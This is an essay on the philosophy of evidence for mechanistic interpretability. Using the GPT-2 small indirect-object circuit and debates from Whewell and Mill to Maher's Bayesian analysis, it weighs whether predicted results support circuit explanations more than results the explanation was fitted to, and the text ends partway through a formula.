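# Prediction versus after-the-fact fit as evidence for mechanistic explanations of neural networks

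## Circuit explanations, prediction and accommodation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by describing the internal parts that produce the behavior. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets these weights through repeated small corrections on example data, and no engineer specifies how the finished network should work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, as a result, researchers can read every weight, compute the output for any input and intervene at any point, yet still not understand the system.

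Researchers support circuit explanations with experimental results. They already had some of these results when they built the explanation, and they made it fit them. Other results fit even though the researchers did not use them to build it. Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries over whether a theory gains more support from a result that its author did not use.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behavior. The explanations discussed here are *circuit accounts*, which identify a circuit and state what each part computes and how the parts combine. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) places these accounts in the older family of mechanistic explanations. Such explanations are used in biology as well as computing, and they name parts and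 activities and show how their organization brings about a phenomenon.

### The indirect-object circuit

A much-studied example concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. A language model takes text, split into words or word fragments (tokens), and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that breaks off just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject.

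They generated sentences of this form from 15 templates, with names, places and objects drawn at random, and measured the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. These measures ignore every other word in the vocabulary. When all words are counted, the model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

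GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*. A head working at one position in the text assigns weights to the positions up to that point (it "attends" to some more than others). It then copies information from them into a running store of numbers at its own position, which later layers read. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads carry out a procedure a person could follow by hand: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), strike out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

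*Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is repeated and where it appeared earlier. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal and pass it to the *name mover heads*, steering their attention away from both Johns. The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some of the others detect the repetition by a second route, and two heads make the correct answer less likely, for which the paper offers only speculative explanations.

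This account is based on two kinds of experiment. One is *ablation*, which removes or neutralizes a component to see how the output changes. The simplest method is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the average level of what they receive. Wang and colleagues instead replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average preserves what those sentences have in common but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

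*Activation patching* replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, to test its causal role. One such experiment ran the model on ordinary sentences but replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with what they produce when the first "John" and "Mary" are swapped. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favored the wrong name even though the input sentence was unchanged. Also reversing the signal about which name was repeated lowered the difference to −3.16. Reversing only that name signal, with the position signal intact, left it at 1.77, so most of the information these heads pass on seems to be about position.

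To find the heads, Wang and colleagues used a narrower variant, path patching, which alters what one head contributes to one chosen destination and leaves its other effects unchanged. Working backward from the output, they found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits, and they called the helpful ones name movers. They then patched the paths into the name movers and found four S-inhibition heads, and patched the paths into those to find the heads that detect repetition. At each stage they guessed a head's function from where it attended, then tested the guess. For example, the name movers attended strongly to the correct name, which suggested that these heads might copy whatever they attended to. To test this, the researchers fed names directly through the heads' weights and found the same name among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time,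 compared with less than 20% for an average head.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly dropped by only 5%. Other late heads had taken over the copying. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as *backup name mover heads*, a selection they call arbitrary.

The finished circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when every attention head outside it was ablated. That is a good score, but it does not distinguish this circuit from others. A smaller one, without the backup heads or the two contrary heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the finished circuit was off by 0.46. Removing whole classes of heads at a time did provide evidence against the smaller circuit. A targeted search found more serious problems with both circuits. It turned up sets of heads whose removal affected circuit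 and model very differently, and for the finished circuit the gap reached 87% of the original logit difference. Researchers still use the case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits GPT-2 small on the same task, partly because there is existing circuit research to compare against.

### Prediction and accommodation

A theory that fits some evidence *accommodates* it if the evidence was used to build the theory, and *predicts* it if not. Suppose the fuse in a shared flat has blown on six evenings, and someone has logged which appliances were running each time. Ana reads all six entries and concludes that the fuse blows when the heater and the kettle run together. Her theory accommodates all six evenings. Ben reads only the first three entries, reaches the same conclusion, and then finds that the other three agree with it. His theory accommodates three evenings and predicts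 three.

Ana and Ben hold the same theory and have the same log, yet most people are somewhat inclined to favor Ben. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013), a survey of the philosophical debate, illustrates this intuition with a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts her theory to fit the result, then publicly announces the result as a prediction. She has plainly cheated, but it would be hard to say what she gained by it if prediction gave a theory no extra support.

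Work on a single circuit can involve both prediction and accommodation. Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit because an ablation exposed them, so the circuit accommodates that result. They had their guess about the name movers before they ran the copying test, so that test checked a prediction. They also used the circuit to predict a type of sentence on which the model would do badly.

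### Whewell against Mill

The dispute over prediction took its classic form in the 1840s. William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science, published his *Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* in 1840, and John Stuart Mill disagreed with it in his *System of Logic* three years later. Whewell recounts this in *On the Philosophy of Discovery, Chapters Historical and Critical*.

Whewell held that a theory gains more support from correctly predicting unknown facts than it could from explaining known ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* quotes his reason, that such agreement is "nothing strange, if the theory be true, but quite unaccountable, if it be not". The standard example is Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 by looking where calculations from Newton's theory placed it. Whewell valued it even more when a theory explained facts of a different kind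 from those that suggested it, which he called *consilience*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Mill replied that fulfilled predictions serve to "impress the ignorant vulgar". He argued that the wave theory of light already matched the behavior of light in many respects, so some laws of light must coincide with the laws of waves, and one more match should not be surprising. In his view, this did not show that light consists of vibrations in an elastic ether, as wave theorists then believed, because some other cause might obey the same laws.

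Whewell compared the successful theorist to a person who copies a long inscription and correctly guesses the last few letters, which are hidden. He thought that person had surely understood the text. Mill answered that a mistaken reading that fit all the visible letters would probably fit the few hidden ones too.

On the example of light, later physics supports Mill more than Whewell, since physicists gave up the ether but kept much of the mathematics. But Mill's answer about the inscription works only if the hidden part is short and much like the rest. We have no particular reason to expect a mistaken reading to fit a second inscription on another subject, so in that case Whewell's preference for facts of a different kind looks well founded.

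### From unknown facts to unused facts

Whewell was thinking of facts that nobody yet knew. In the twentieth century Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos also tied novelty to time, counting a prediction as novel only if the fact was unknown when the theorist constructed the theory. This is called *temporal novelty*. Its drawback is that a theory's support depends on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers had known for decades about a small anomaly in the orbit of Mercury when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. Under the temporal rule this success could not count as a prediction, but it would have counted in full if astronomers had first made the same measurement a few years after the theory appeared.

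Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that the Mercury result was novel in the sense that matters, because Einstein had not used it in constructing the theory. Later writers settled on this idea and called it *use-novelty*. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, however long the evidence has been known. Ben's last three evenings are use-novel even though the fuse had already blown on all of them.

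The change made the criterion harder to apply. A date is usually easy to check, as Douglas and Magnus observe, but it is much harder to establish what went into somebody's reasoning. Theorists may tailor a theory to a fact they know without noticing. Michael Gardner therefore suggested in 1982 asking, for practical purposes, whether the theorist knew the fact. Other philosophers, including Jarrett Leplin, doubted that a theorist's knowledge and intentions could affect how well supported the theory is. John Worrall came to a version that avoids psychology by asking whether the theorist *needed* the fact to arrive at the theory, regardless of what actually happened.

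The problem of hidden knowledge has since appeared in interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, describes the indirect-object circuit and its classes of attention heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues did it at Redwood Research. If an automated researcher built on such a model runs experiments and reports the same circuit, the match may come more from recall than from the experiments.

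### Weak and strong predictivism

*Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. According to Douglas and Magnus, predictivists now largely agree that accommodated evidence gives some support, and the debate is over whether prediction gives more.

Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivism holds that it is a sign of something else that matters, such as a theory's explanatory power or the soundness of the method behind it. Ana could have written "heater and kettle together, or the toaster on a wet Thursday", adding the last clause just to fit one awkward evening. Ben could not have added a clause for an evening he had not read about, so a weak predictivist who has not seen the two theories will trust his more. If the weak predictivist then reads the theories and finds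 them identical, this preference may well disappear, at least if nothing else important remains hidden, whereas a strong predictivist will still prefer Ben's.

The weak view has few opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Roger White's remark that it "is not controversial", and even some declared critics of predictivism concede a form of it. Douglas and Magnus prefer a variant in which prediction is a sign of several merits at once. They add that working scientists never have the complete view of theory and evidence that would make this sign unnecessary.

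Two circuit accounts of a neural network may fit the same observations, though one was fixed before its author had consulted some of them and the other after its author had seen them all. Does the account fixed earlier deserve more confidence, and if so, why? Some Bayesian arguments, which treat support as a matter of probabilities, imply that the order by itself makes no difference, though an outsider may still learn something from it about how each account came to be.

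### Two things to be confident about

"More confidence" can mean more confidence that the account describes the mechanism, or more confidence that it will predict correctly again. Whewell and Mill argued partly at cross purposes on this point. Mill was ready to expect that the wave theory would keep giving right answers, but he denied that those answers revealed what light is.

An account can make good predictions even if it has no mechanism behind it, or has a wrong one. Douglas and Magnus recount that Bode's Law, an eighteenth-century formula for the sizes of planetary orbits, correctly gave the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, although nobody knew of any reason why it should. Neptune was later found far from where the formula put it. Philosophers who doubt that success shows truth also point to Ptolemy's astronomy, which made successful novel predictions even though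 it placed the Earth at the center. They also cite the search for Neptune, because John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier calculated where the planet should be using assumptions that later proved false.

The same gap exists in a neural network, where many different algorithms can produce identical outputs. Wang and colleagues used *faithfulness* to mean how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, which the 87% figure measures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioral faithfulness and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the steps inside the network. *Faithfulness* without an adjective is best kept for the second meaning, because a circuit explanation claims that the internal steps match, and matching outputs alone cannot establish that.

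A correct description of a mechanism can also lead to wrong predictions. On the evidence, the name mover heads copy the correct name to the output when the model is intact. Someone who knew only that would have expected the model to fail without them, but its performance barely dropped.

Whether someone needs confidence in an explanation's forecasts or in the mechanism it describes depends on what they plan to do. A reliable record of forecasts is enough to judge whether GPT-2 small will pick the right name in the next thousand sentences from the same templates. But an engineer who wants to predict what else will change when they alter the S-inhibition heads has to be right about the mechanism.

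## What counts as a new prediction about a neural network

Anyone with the weights of GPT-2 small can find out how it completes any sentence by running it, whereas astronomers had to point a telescope at the sky to check whether Neptune was where Newton's theory placed it. Training has already fixed the weights, so the same input always produces the same scores for the next word. Which outputs people have already seen depends partly on which inputs somebody happened to run.

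Unknown facts about a neural network are very easy to produce. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 generated sentences. A correct forecast of the model's output on one more sentence from the same generator would be novel under the temporal criterion, because nobody had seen that output. Yet running the program slightly longer would have recorded it too, without changing the circuit or the case for it. Use-novelty helps only a little, because Wang and colleagues built their account to fit sentences from the same 15 templates, even though they didn't use that particular sentence. A useful notion of novelty for networks therefore has to consider how much a test differs from the data behind the account, as well as whether anyone had seen the result.

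### Fitted data and new data

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list a number of *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They separate fit to known data, which they call accuracy, from success on new data, which they call fruitfulness:

Accuracy: Acc(E) = P(x_T | E)

Fruitfulness: Fruit(E) = P(x_I | E)

E is the explanation, x_T is the data the researcher fitted it to, and x_I is data that was "not accessible" when the researcher made the explanation. The two formulas give the probability of x_T and of x_I, respectively, if E holds. Neither gives new data extra weight. The preference for new data comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's separate judgment that fruitfulness is one of the three virtues that matter most when choosing between explanations.

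The other two are simplicity and being *hard to vary*. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it improves log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) is its complexity. The Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone visits Hades is easy to vary, because other gods would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, because every detail is needed to explain the seasons. This formula also uses only the fitted data, so of the three criteria, only fruitfulness scores an explanation on anything else.

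All of a network's outputs are accessible, so for networks "not accessible" has to mean data that the researcher had not consulted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare fruitfulness to a score on a test set, which can come from the same distribution as the fitted data or from a different one. If the distribution is the same, the researcher could plausibly have seen the new results before forming the explanation. If it is different, the explanation prompts the researcher to look for observations that might refute it and that they would otherwise have had no reason to make. Whether a prediction counts as new in this second sense depends much less on which experiments someone happened to run.

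In their table of methods, they give circuit analysis a cross for fruitfulness, the lowest of three marks. Under their rubric, a cross means that a method checks explanations only against current data, with none held out. Because the mark rates the method's standards, a particular circuit could still predict well. The cross is also hard to reconcile with their discussion, where they credit circuit analysis with attention to "Novel Success under interventions". It seems too harsh for the whole field, since some circuit researchers do test on held-out data.

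### Unseen inputs with familiar patterns

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ask when a network's correct answer counts as a prediction in the philosophers' sense. They are discussing the outputs of models, not explanations of models. They treat the trained network as the theory and its training data as the evidence used to build the theory.

They trained an image-recognition network to detect whether breast cancer had spread to lymph node tissue, using patches from one Dutch hospital. They tested it on held-out slides from that hospital and on 34,904 patches from a second hospital that prepares and stains its slides differently. They measured the probability that the network rates a random cancerous patch above a random non-cancerous one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over five training runs, this averaged 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the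 second.

Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a correct answer on one of these test patches is not a prediction merely because the network had never seen the patch. In their view, training selects a network for the patterns in its data, not for individual images. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in defining a pattern as a regularity that allows an image to be described more briefly than by listing all its pixels. A held-back patch from the first hospital has the same cancer and staining patterns as the training patches, so a correct answer on it is an accommodation. A patch from the second hospital shares the cancer patterns but has unfamiliar staining, so a correct answer on it is part accommodation and part prediction. A pure prediction would require an input that shares no patterns with the training data, and the network could then be right only by luck.

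To place outputs on this continuum they define a *prediction score*. A late layer of the network turns each image x into 512 numbers, written z(x), which act as coordinates. Images that the network treats alike lie close together. Pizzochero and Ratti scale all these vectors to length 1, find the k training images nearest to x, and divide the average distance to them by √2:

S = D_k(x) / √2, where D_k(x) = (1/k) × the sum of the distances from z(x) to its k nearest training images

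Two images can be at most √2 apart in this space, so S runs from 0, where the new image matches its neighbors exactly, to 1, where it has nothing in common with any of them. With k set to 10, correct answers on the second hospital's patches had a median score of 0.11 and a maximum of 0.36, while wrong answers had a median of 0.19. Pizzochero and Ratti also tested ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters, by hiding parts of 300 proteins that entered a database years after the model was trained. Correct answers had a median score of 0.17. They conclude that most successful outputs are closer to accommodation than to prediction, and that more prediction-like outputs are more likely to be wrong.

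The score is open to doubt because it measures distance in the network's own representation. Training may have made the network insensitive to staining, in which case two visibly different patches could have the same representation. Correct answers from the two hospitals scored almost alike, with medians of 0.10 to 0.18 at the first and 0.10 to 0.19 at the second, depending on k. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence that the second hospital's outputs are mostly accommodation, but it might also mean that the score doesn't capture the difference they describe.

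The argument about patterns does not depend on the score, and much of it applies to circuit accounts, with the prompts used to find the circuit in place of the training images. A new prompt from the same template shares nearly all the patterns of the old ones, so a correct prediction about it is close to accommodation. But researchers can also test a circuit account by removing attention heads and seeing what happens. Training never selected GPT-2 small for its behavior with three heads missing, and an account of the intact network might not have been built to fit that behavior either.

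### Four kinds of test

Tests of a circuit account fall into roughly four kinds, ranked here from nearest to farthest from the data used to build it.

Held-out prompts from the same template are the new cases closest to the data used to develop an explanation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included the indirect-object task in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits. They generated 40,000 sentences and kept a private test set with names and objects that appear in none of the public training or test sentences. Researchers upload a circuit without seeing the sentences that will test it. This test can expose a circuit that depends on quirks of particular names, and it would be enough for the middle mark in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rubric, but it gives little information about whether the explanation holds for sentences with a different structure.

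An explanation can also be tested on inputs of a different kind. The procedure that Wang and colleagues proposed strikes out every name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) repeated the correct name as well, by adding "Mary was happy" between the part about the store and the part about the drink. The procedure then strikes out both names and has none left to output. They also wrote a version in which "Mary" appears three times, and ran 200 sentences of each type through the full model and through the circuit with everything else ablated.

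| Sentences | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Correct name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Correct name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

When the correct name was repeated once, GPT-2 small still preferred it to the wrong one about 89% of the time. The isolated circuit did so even more often, which counts against it because a good account should match the model's performance, not exceed it. Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation, which had cut the paths through which the repetition of "Mary" could reach the duplicate token heads. These heads therefore registered only the repeated "John", and the circuit suppressed the wrong name every time. When the researchers searched for circuits again on the new sentences, they found all the original heads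 plus some extra connections from the added words. The results supported the list of heads but not the procedure that the heads supposedly carry out. More sentences of the original form could not have revealed this, because only one name repeats in them.

Some changes of wording alter a model's circuit much more than others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same grammatical task triggered circuits with little overlap in GPT-2 small. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits in models that grade text and found that rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data did. In one case the original and reworded circuits overlapped by 74.9%, while circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 70%. How far a new template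 is from the old one is therefore partly an empirical question. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes using circuits found on numeric arithmetic to predict success and failure on verbal versions.

Interventions that nobody has tried usually depart further from the evidence an explanation was built on. Wang and colleagues' *completeness* criterion provides many of them. If a circuit C is complete, it and the full model M should still behave alike after any subset K of the circuit's heads is removed from both, so the difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where F is the average logit difference. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million. A researcher could pick two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head, write down what the logit difference should be without them, and then run the experiment. Ordinary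 text may never put the network into such a state, so its past outputs give little guidance. But removing one more head from a class that researchers have already mapped thoroughly may depart less from the existing evidence than the sentences that repeat both names do.

The most distant predictions are about other models, or the same model at a later stage of training. Mueller and colleagues ran the indirect-object task on four language models, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 99% correctly, compared with 92% for GPT-2 small. Someone could forecast from the GPT-2 account that Qwen also has heads that detect the repeated name and steer other heads away from it. However, Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. If the forecast failed, the account of GPT-2 small could still be correct,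 because the forecast also depends on the assumption that training leads different networks to the same solution. Forecasts about later training stages depend on a similar assumption, since further training could replace one circuit with another.

### Functional novelty and uniqueness

Distance from the fitted data is not enough on its own, because a result can come from a very different setting and still be just what everyone expected. The philosopher Mario Alai adds this consideration. Alai (2013), in *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument*, sets three conditions for a datum to be novel with respect to a theory:

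1. The theorist did not need it to build the theory or to choose the auxiliary assumptions.
2. It was improbable beforehand.
3. It differs in kind from the data that the theorist did need.

He calls this novelty *functional* rather than historical because it depends on the datum's value as evidence, regardless of what the theorist knew or intended. The evidence is meant to support the no-miracle argument, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Improbability and difference in kind both come in degrees, so functional novelty does too.

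Much of a new prediction's value as evidence comes from the second condition, because a false theory is unlikely to imply an improbable result that turns out to be correct. But Alai (2023), in *Bayesian "No Miracle Argument" and the Priors of Truth*, cautions that a quick version of this reasoning commits the base-rate fallacy. If nearly all candidate theories are false, a fair number of them can still succeed by luck, even if each has only a small chance of doing so.

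According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jarrett Leplin counts a result as novel for a theory only if an adequate reconstruction of the reasoning behind the theory does not need the result or any generalization of it. He adds a *uniqueness condition* that when the theory first predicts a result of this type, no alternative theory gives a viable reason to expect it. If two incompatible theories predict the same result, at least one of them succeeded by chance, and if chance can explain one success, it can explain the other.

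Critics object to both requirements. Richard Healey argued that the first might rule out every result, because one can always include the result in the weakest premises that imply the theory, as one option in an "either-or" statement. Husain Sarkar and James Ladyman objected that the uniqueness condition arbitrarily favors theories based on when they were proposed. A rival that appears a year later and explains the same result threatens the first theory just as much as one that existed from the start.

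This objection seems right, and it matters especially for neural networks because researchers have already published incompatible accounts of the same model. A circuit account should not keep its credit just because its rival came out later. Alai's version handles this better because it allows the same datum to be functionally novel for two theories, in which case the no-miracle argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other. We can still compare a theory with its rivals, as Leplin proposed, without referring to time, as long as we include rivals that turn up later.

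### Forecasts that extrapolation would also make

The simplest alternative to any circuit explanation is to assume that the network will keep behaving as it has so far. Suppose a researcher uses the indirect-object circuit to predict that GPT-2 small will prefer the correct name in sentence 100,001. The prediction will very probably succeed, but the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of the previous sentences, and anyone who knew that figure would have made the same prediction without examining the network's internals.

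This success barely counts on Alai's conditions. It passes the first, because the researcher did not need that sentence, but the result was highly probable beforehand and of exactly the same kind as the earlier data. It also fails Leplin's uniqueness condition, at least if extrapolation counts as an alternative theory. That condition concerns whether there was another viable reason to expect the result, and a 99.3% record is a very good one, though a defender of the circuit might object that extrapolation explains nothing and so is not a theory. Even if the circuit account had made the correct name certain, one success would favor it over extrapolation by a factor of only 1/0.993, or about 1.007.

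Researchers can also extrapolate from earlier interventions. After removing several heads one at a time, they can add up the separate effects to forecast the effect of removing them together. If an explanation predicts the same number, being right is only weak evidence for it. A correct prediction would be stronger evidence if it differed from that forecast, for example if the explanation implied that other heads would compensate and make the combined effect much smaller than the sum.

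Before running a test, a researcher can write down what extrapolation and the account each imply, and give the account credit mainly where the two differ. They differ on the sentences that repeat both names. Someone extrapolating from the original sentences would have expected GPT-2 small to choose the correct name nearly every time, while the proposed procedure gives no reason to prefer either name. The model chose the correct name about 89% of the time, by a smaller margin than on the original sentences. The procedure gave a reason to expect worse performance, which extrapolation did not, but extrapolation came much closer to the actual rate. The enlarged circuits that Nainani and colleagues found afterward account for the extra repetition, but this is an after-the-fact fit, because the search for them used sentences of the same form.

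## Why the order of theory and evidence might not matter, and what it can reveal

Suppose Nainani and colleagues had written down their enlarged circuit before running GPT-2 small on any sentence in which "Mary" appears twice. The circuit would have had the same heads and connections, and the model would have given the same outputs. Critics of predictivism doubt that the evidence could support the circuit any differently, since both would be unchanged.

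Bayes' rule makes their argument precise. It gives the probability that a hypothesis H is true in light of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence (its prior), P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose a circuit account has a prior of 0.3 and gives an experimental result a probability of 0.9, while the result would have a probability of 0.2 if the account were false. P(E) is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41, and the account's probability rises to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The calculation is the same whether someone wrote the account before or after the experiment, because P(E | H) depends only on what the account says.

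Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, points out that several philosophers have argued along these lines, including Carl Hempel and, surprisingly, Lakatos. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, gives the name *biographicalism* to the view that a theory's support can depend on what its author knew and intended, which scientific papers often leave out. He considers predictivism a paradox because it seems obvious in examples but absurd once we notice that it makes a theory's standing depend on its author's biography.

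### Keynes and Howson on prior probabilities

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" in a 1921 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought prediction seems to count because people who propose a hypothesis before looking at the data usually have some reason for it. In the shared flat, someone who names the heater and the kettle without opening the log probably knows that both draw a lot of current. That knowledge supports the theory in addition to the evidence from the six evenings, and it would support it equally if the person had read the log first. If the person had instead picked two appliances at random, doing so before reading the log would add no support.

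The philosopher Colin Howson made a similar point with probabilities, and Hudson (2006) sets out and criticizes his argument in *Howson on Novel Prediction*. Howson compared a theory that implies the evidence without adjustment with a rival that has a free parameter, whose value its author sets by looking at the evidence. Suppose one theory is that the fuse blows when the two appliances that draw the most power run together. The rival is that two of the flat's five sockets share a faulty connection, but it doesn't specify which two. Each theory has a prior probability of 0.1. Five sockets make ten pairs, so if all pairs are equally likely, the version of the rival in which the heater's and kettle's sockets are the faulty pair has a prior of only 0.01.

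Both theories now imply the log's contents. If the overall probability of those contents was 0.2, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by 1 / 0.2 = 5, raising them to 0.5 and 0.05. The theory that predicted the log is still ten times as probable as the one that accommodated it, just as it was before anyone opened the log.

Hudson objects that the advantage here does not come from prediction. If the heavy-load theory had started at 0.05 and the socket theory at 0.6, the fitted version would have started at 0.06 and finished slightly ahead. He also thinks it is too conservative to give a hypothesis more support because we already favored it. The first objection is correct, but Keynes could accept it, since he denied that prediction has any advantage of its own. The second depends on measuring support by the amount added to a probability. If we measure it by the factor by which the probability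 is multiplied, the log supported both theories equally.

On this explanation, an evaluator with the full record has no reason to prefer prediction. They know what reasons each author had, so they can set the priors directly and ignore whether the theory or the evidence came first.

### A forecast as evidence about a method

Maher agrees that H and E fix the value of P(H | E). He replies that an evaluator often knows more than E, and in particular may know whether the author had E in hand. If O stands for "the evidence went into making the hypothesis", predictivism is the claim that

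P(H | E and not O) > P(H | E and O)

This is compatible with Bayes' rule, and it can be true if O carries information about H. Maher uses a coin example to show how O might do so. One subject watches 99 tosses, which look random, and is then asked for the outcomes of the first 100. She repeats the 99 she saw and predicts heads for the 100th. Another subject writes down 100 outcomes before the first toss. The first 99 tosses all match her list, and her prediction for the 100th is also heads.

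Maher describes two subjects who give the same outcomes for 100 coin tosses, ending with heads. One has seen the first 99 results and reads them back, while the other predicts them all correctly. The people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at about 1/2 for the first subject and near 1 for the second. They reasoned that the first was probably guessing about the last toss, while the second must have some way of knowing.

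A version with ten tosses is easy to work through. Assume that a method is either reliable, which here means always right, or unreliable, which means that it guesses each toss with a 1/2 chance of success. The probability that a given subject's method is reliable (R) starts at 0.2. An unreliable method gets ten forecasts right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After ten correct forecasts,

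P(R | ten correct forecasts) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.996

A subject who has already seen the ten results will state them correctly whether or not her method is any good:

P(R | ten fitted results) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

The difference also affects predictions of the next toss. A reliable method is certain to get it right and an unreliable one has an even chance, so the forecaster's eleventh call has a probability of 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.998 of being correct. For the other subject's call, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

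Hudson uses a similar calculation, taken from Howson and Allan Franklin, and notes that the benefit of forecasting depends on how much we doubted the method at the start. If we had initially given the method a 0.95 chance of being reliable, the subject who fitted the ten results would already have a 0.975 chance of being right about the next toss, and forecasting could add very little.

### What the calculation assumes

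Maher proves the general result from a list of assumptions and shows that most of them are needed. The evaluator must be unsure whether the method is reliable, since a track record cannot change a probability of 0 or 1. Knowing that the author had the evidence must not itself be a clue to the answer. Maher imagines an experimenter who tosses the coin in secret, then runs the fitting version if the last toss was heads and the forecasting version if it was tails, which would make fitting evidence for heads. The mere act of making a forecast also must not be evidence that the method is unreliable.

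He also assumes that a method supplied with the evidence always produces a hypothesis that fits it. Anyone can read back ten coin tosses, but a researcher may fail to find any circuit account that fits ten experiments. If reliable methods always found a fitting account and unreliable ones found one half the time, finding one would raise the probability that the method is reliable from 0.2 to about 0.33.

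The small example also assumes that the ten guesses are independent. Ten sentences from one template may all come out the same way for the same reason, so anyone who guesses the first correctly will get the other nine right too. Ten successes of that kind raise the method's probability only from 0.2 to about 0.33. A researcher who knows GPT-2 small's 99.3% record on the original indirect-object sentences would have a 93% chance of getting all ten new ones right by extrapolation alone, so ten correct forecasts of this kind would raise the method's probability only from 0.2 to 0.21.

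Perfect reliability is also unrealistic, so in the next table the reliable method sometimes makes independent errors, while the unreliable one still guesses. Each entry is the probability that the method is the reliable one, starting from a prior of 0.2.

| Accuracy of the reliable method | 10 of 10 forecasts correct | 9 of 10 correct | 8 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |
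| 90% | 0.989 | 0.908 | 0.524 |
| 70% | 0.879 | 0.756 | 0.570 |

If a reliable method is right 90% of the time rather than always, a perfect record is still almost as strong evidence of reliability, and a single miss no longer proves that the method is guessing. But after ten correct forecasts, the next one has only about a 0.90 chance of being right, compared with 0.998 when a reliable method was assumed never to err. Fitting the ten known results still leaves the probability that the method is reliable at 0.2.

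### When the data already show a pattern

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. One subject predicts the whole sequence in advance, another sees it first, and both expect the alternation to continue. We now trust them about equally on the last toss, even though only one of them predicted the evidence. Lange concluded that the difference in trust in Maher's original example did not come from prediction as such.

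Maher's proof can absorb this example. It implies that

advantage of prediction = (1 − d) × (r₁ − r₂)

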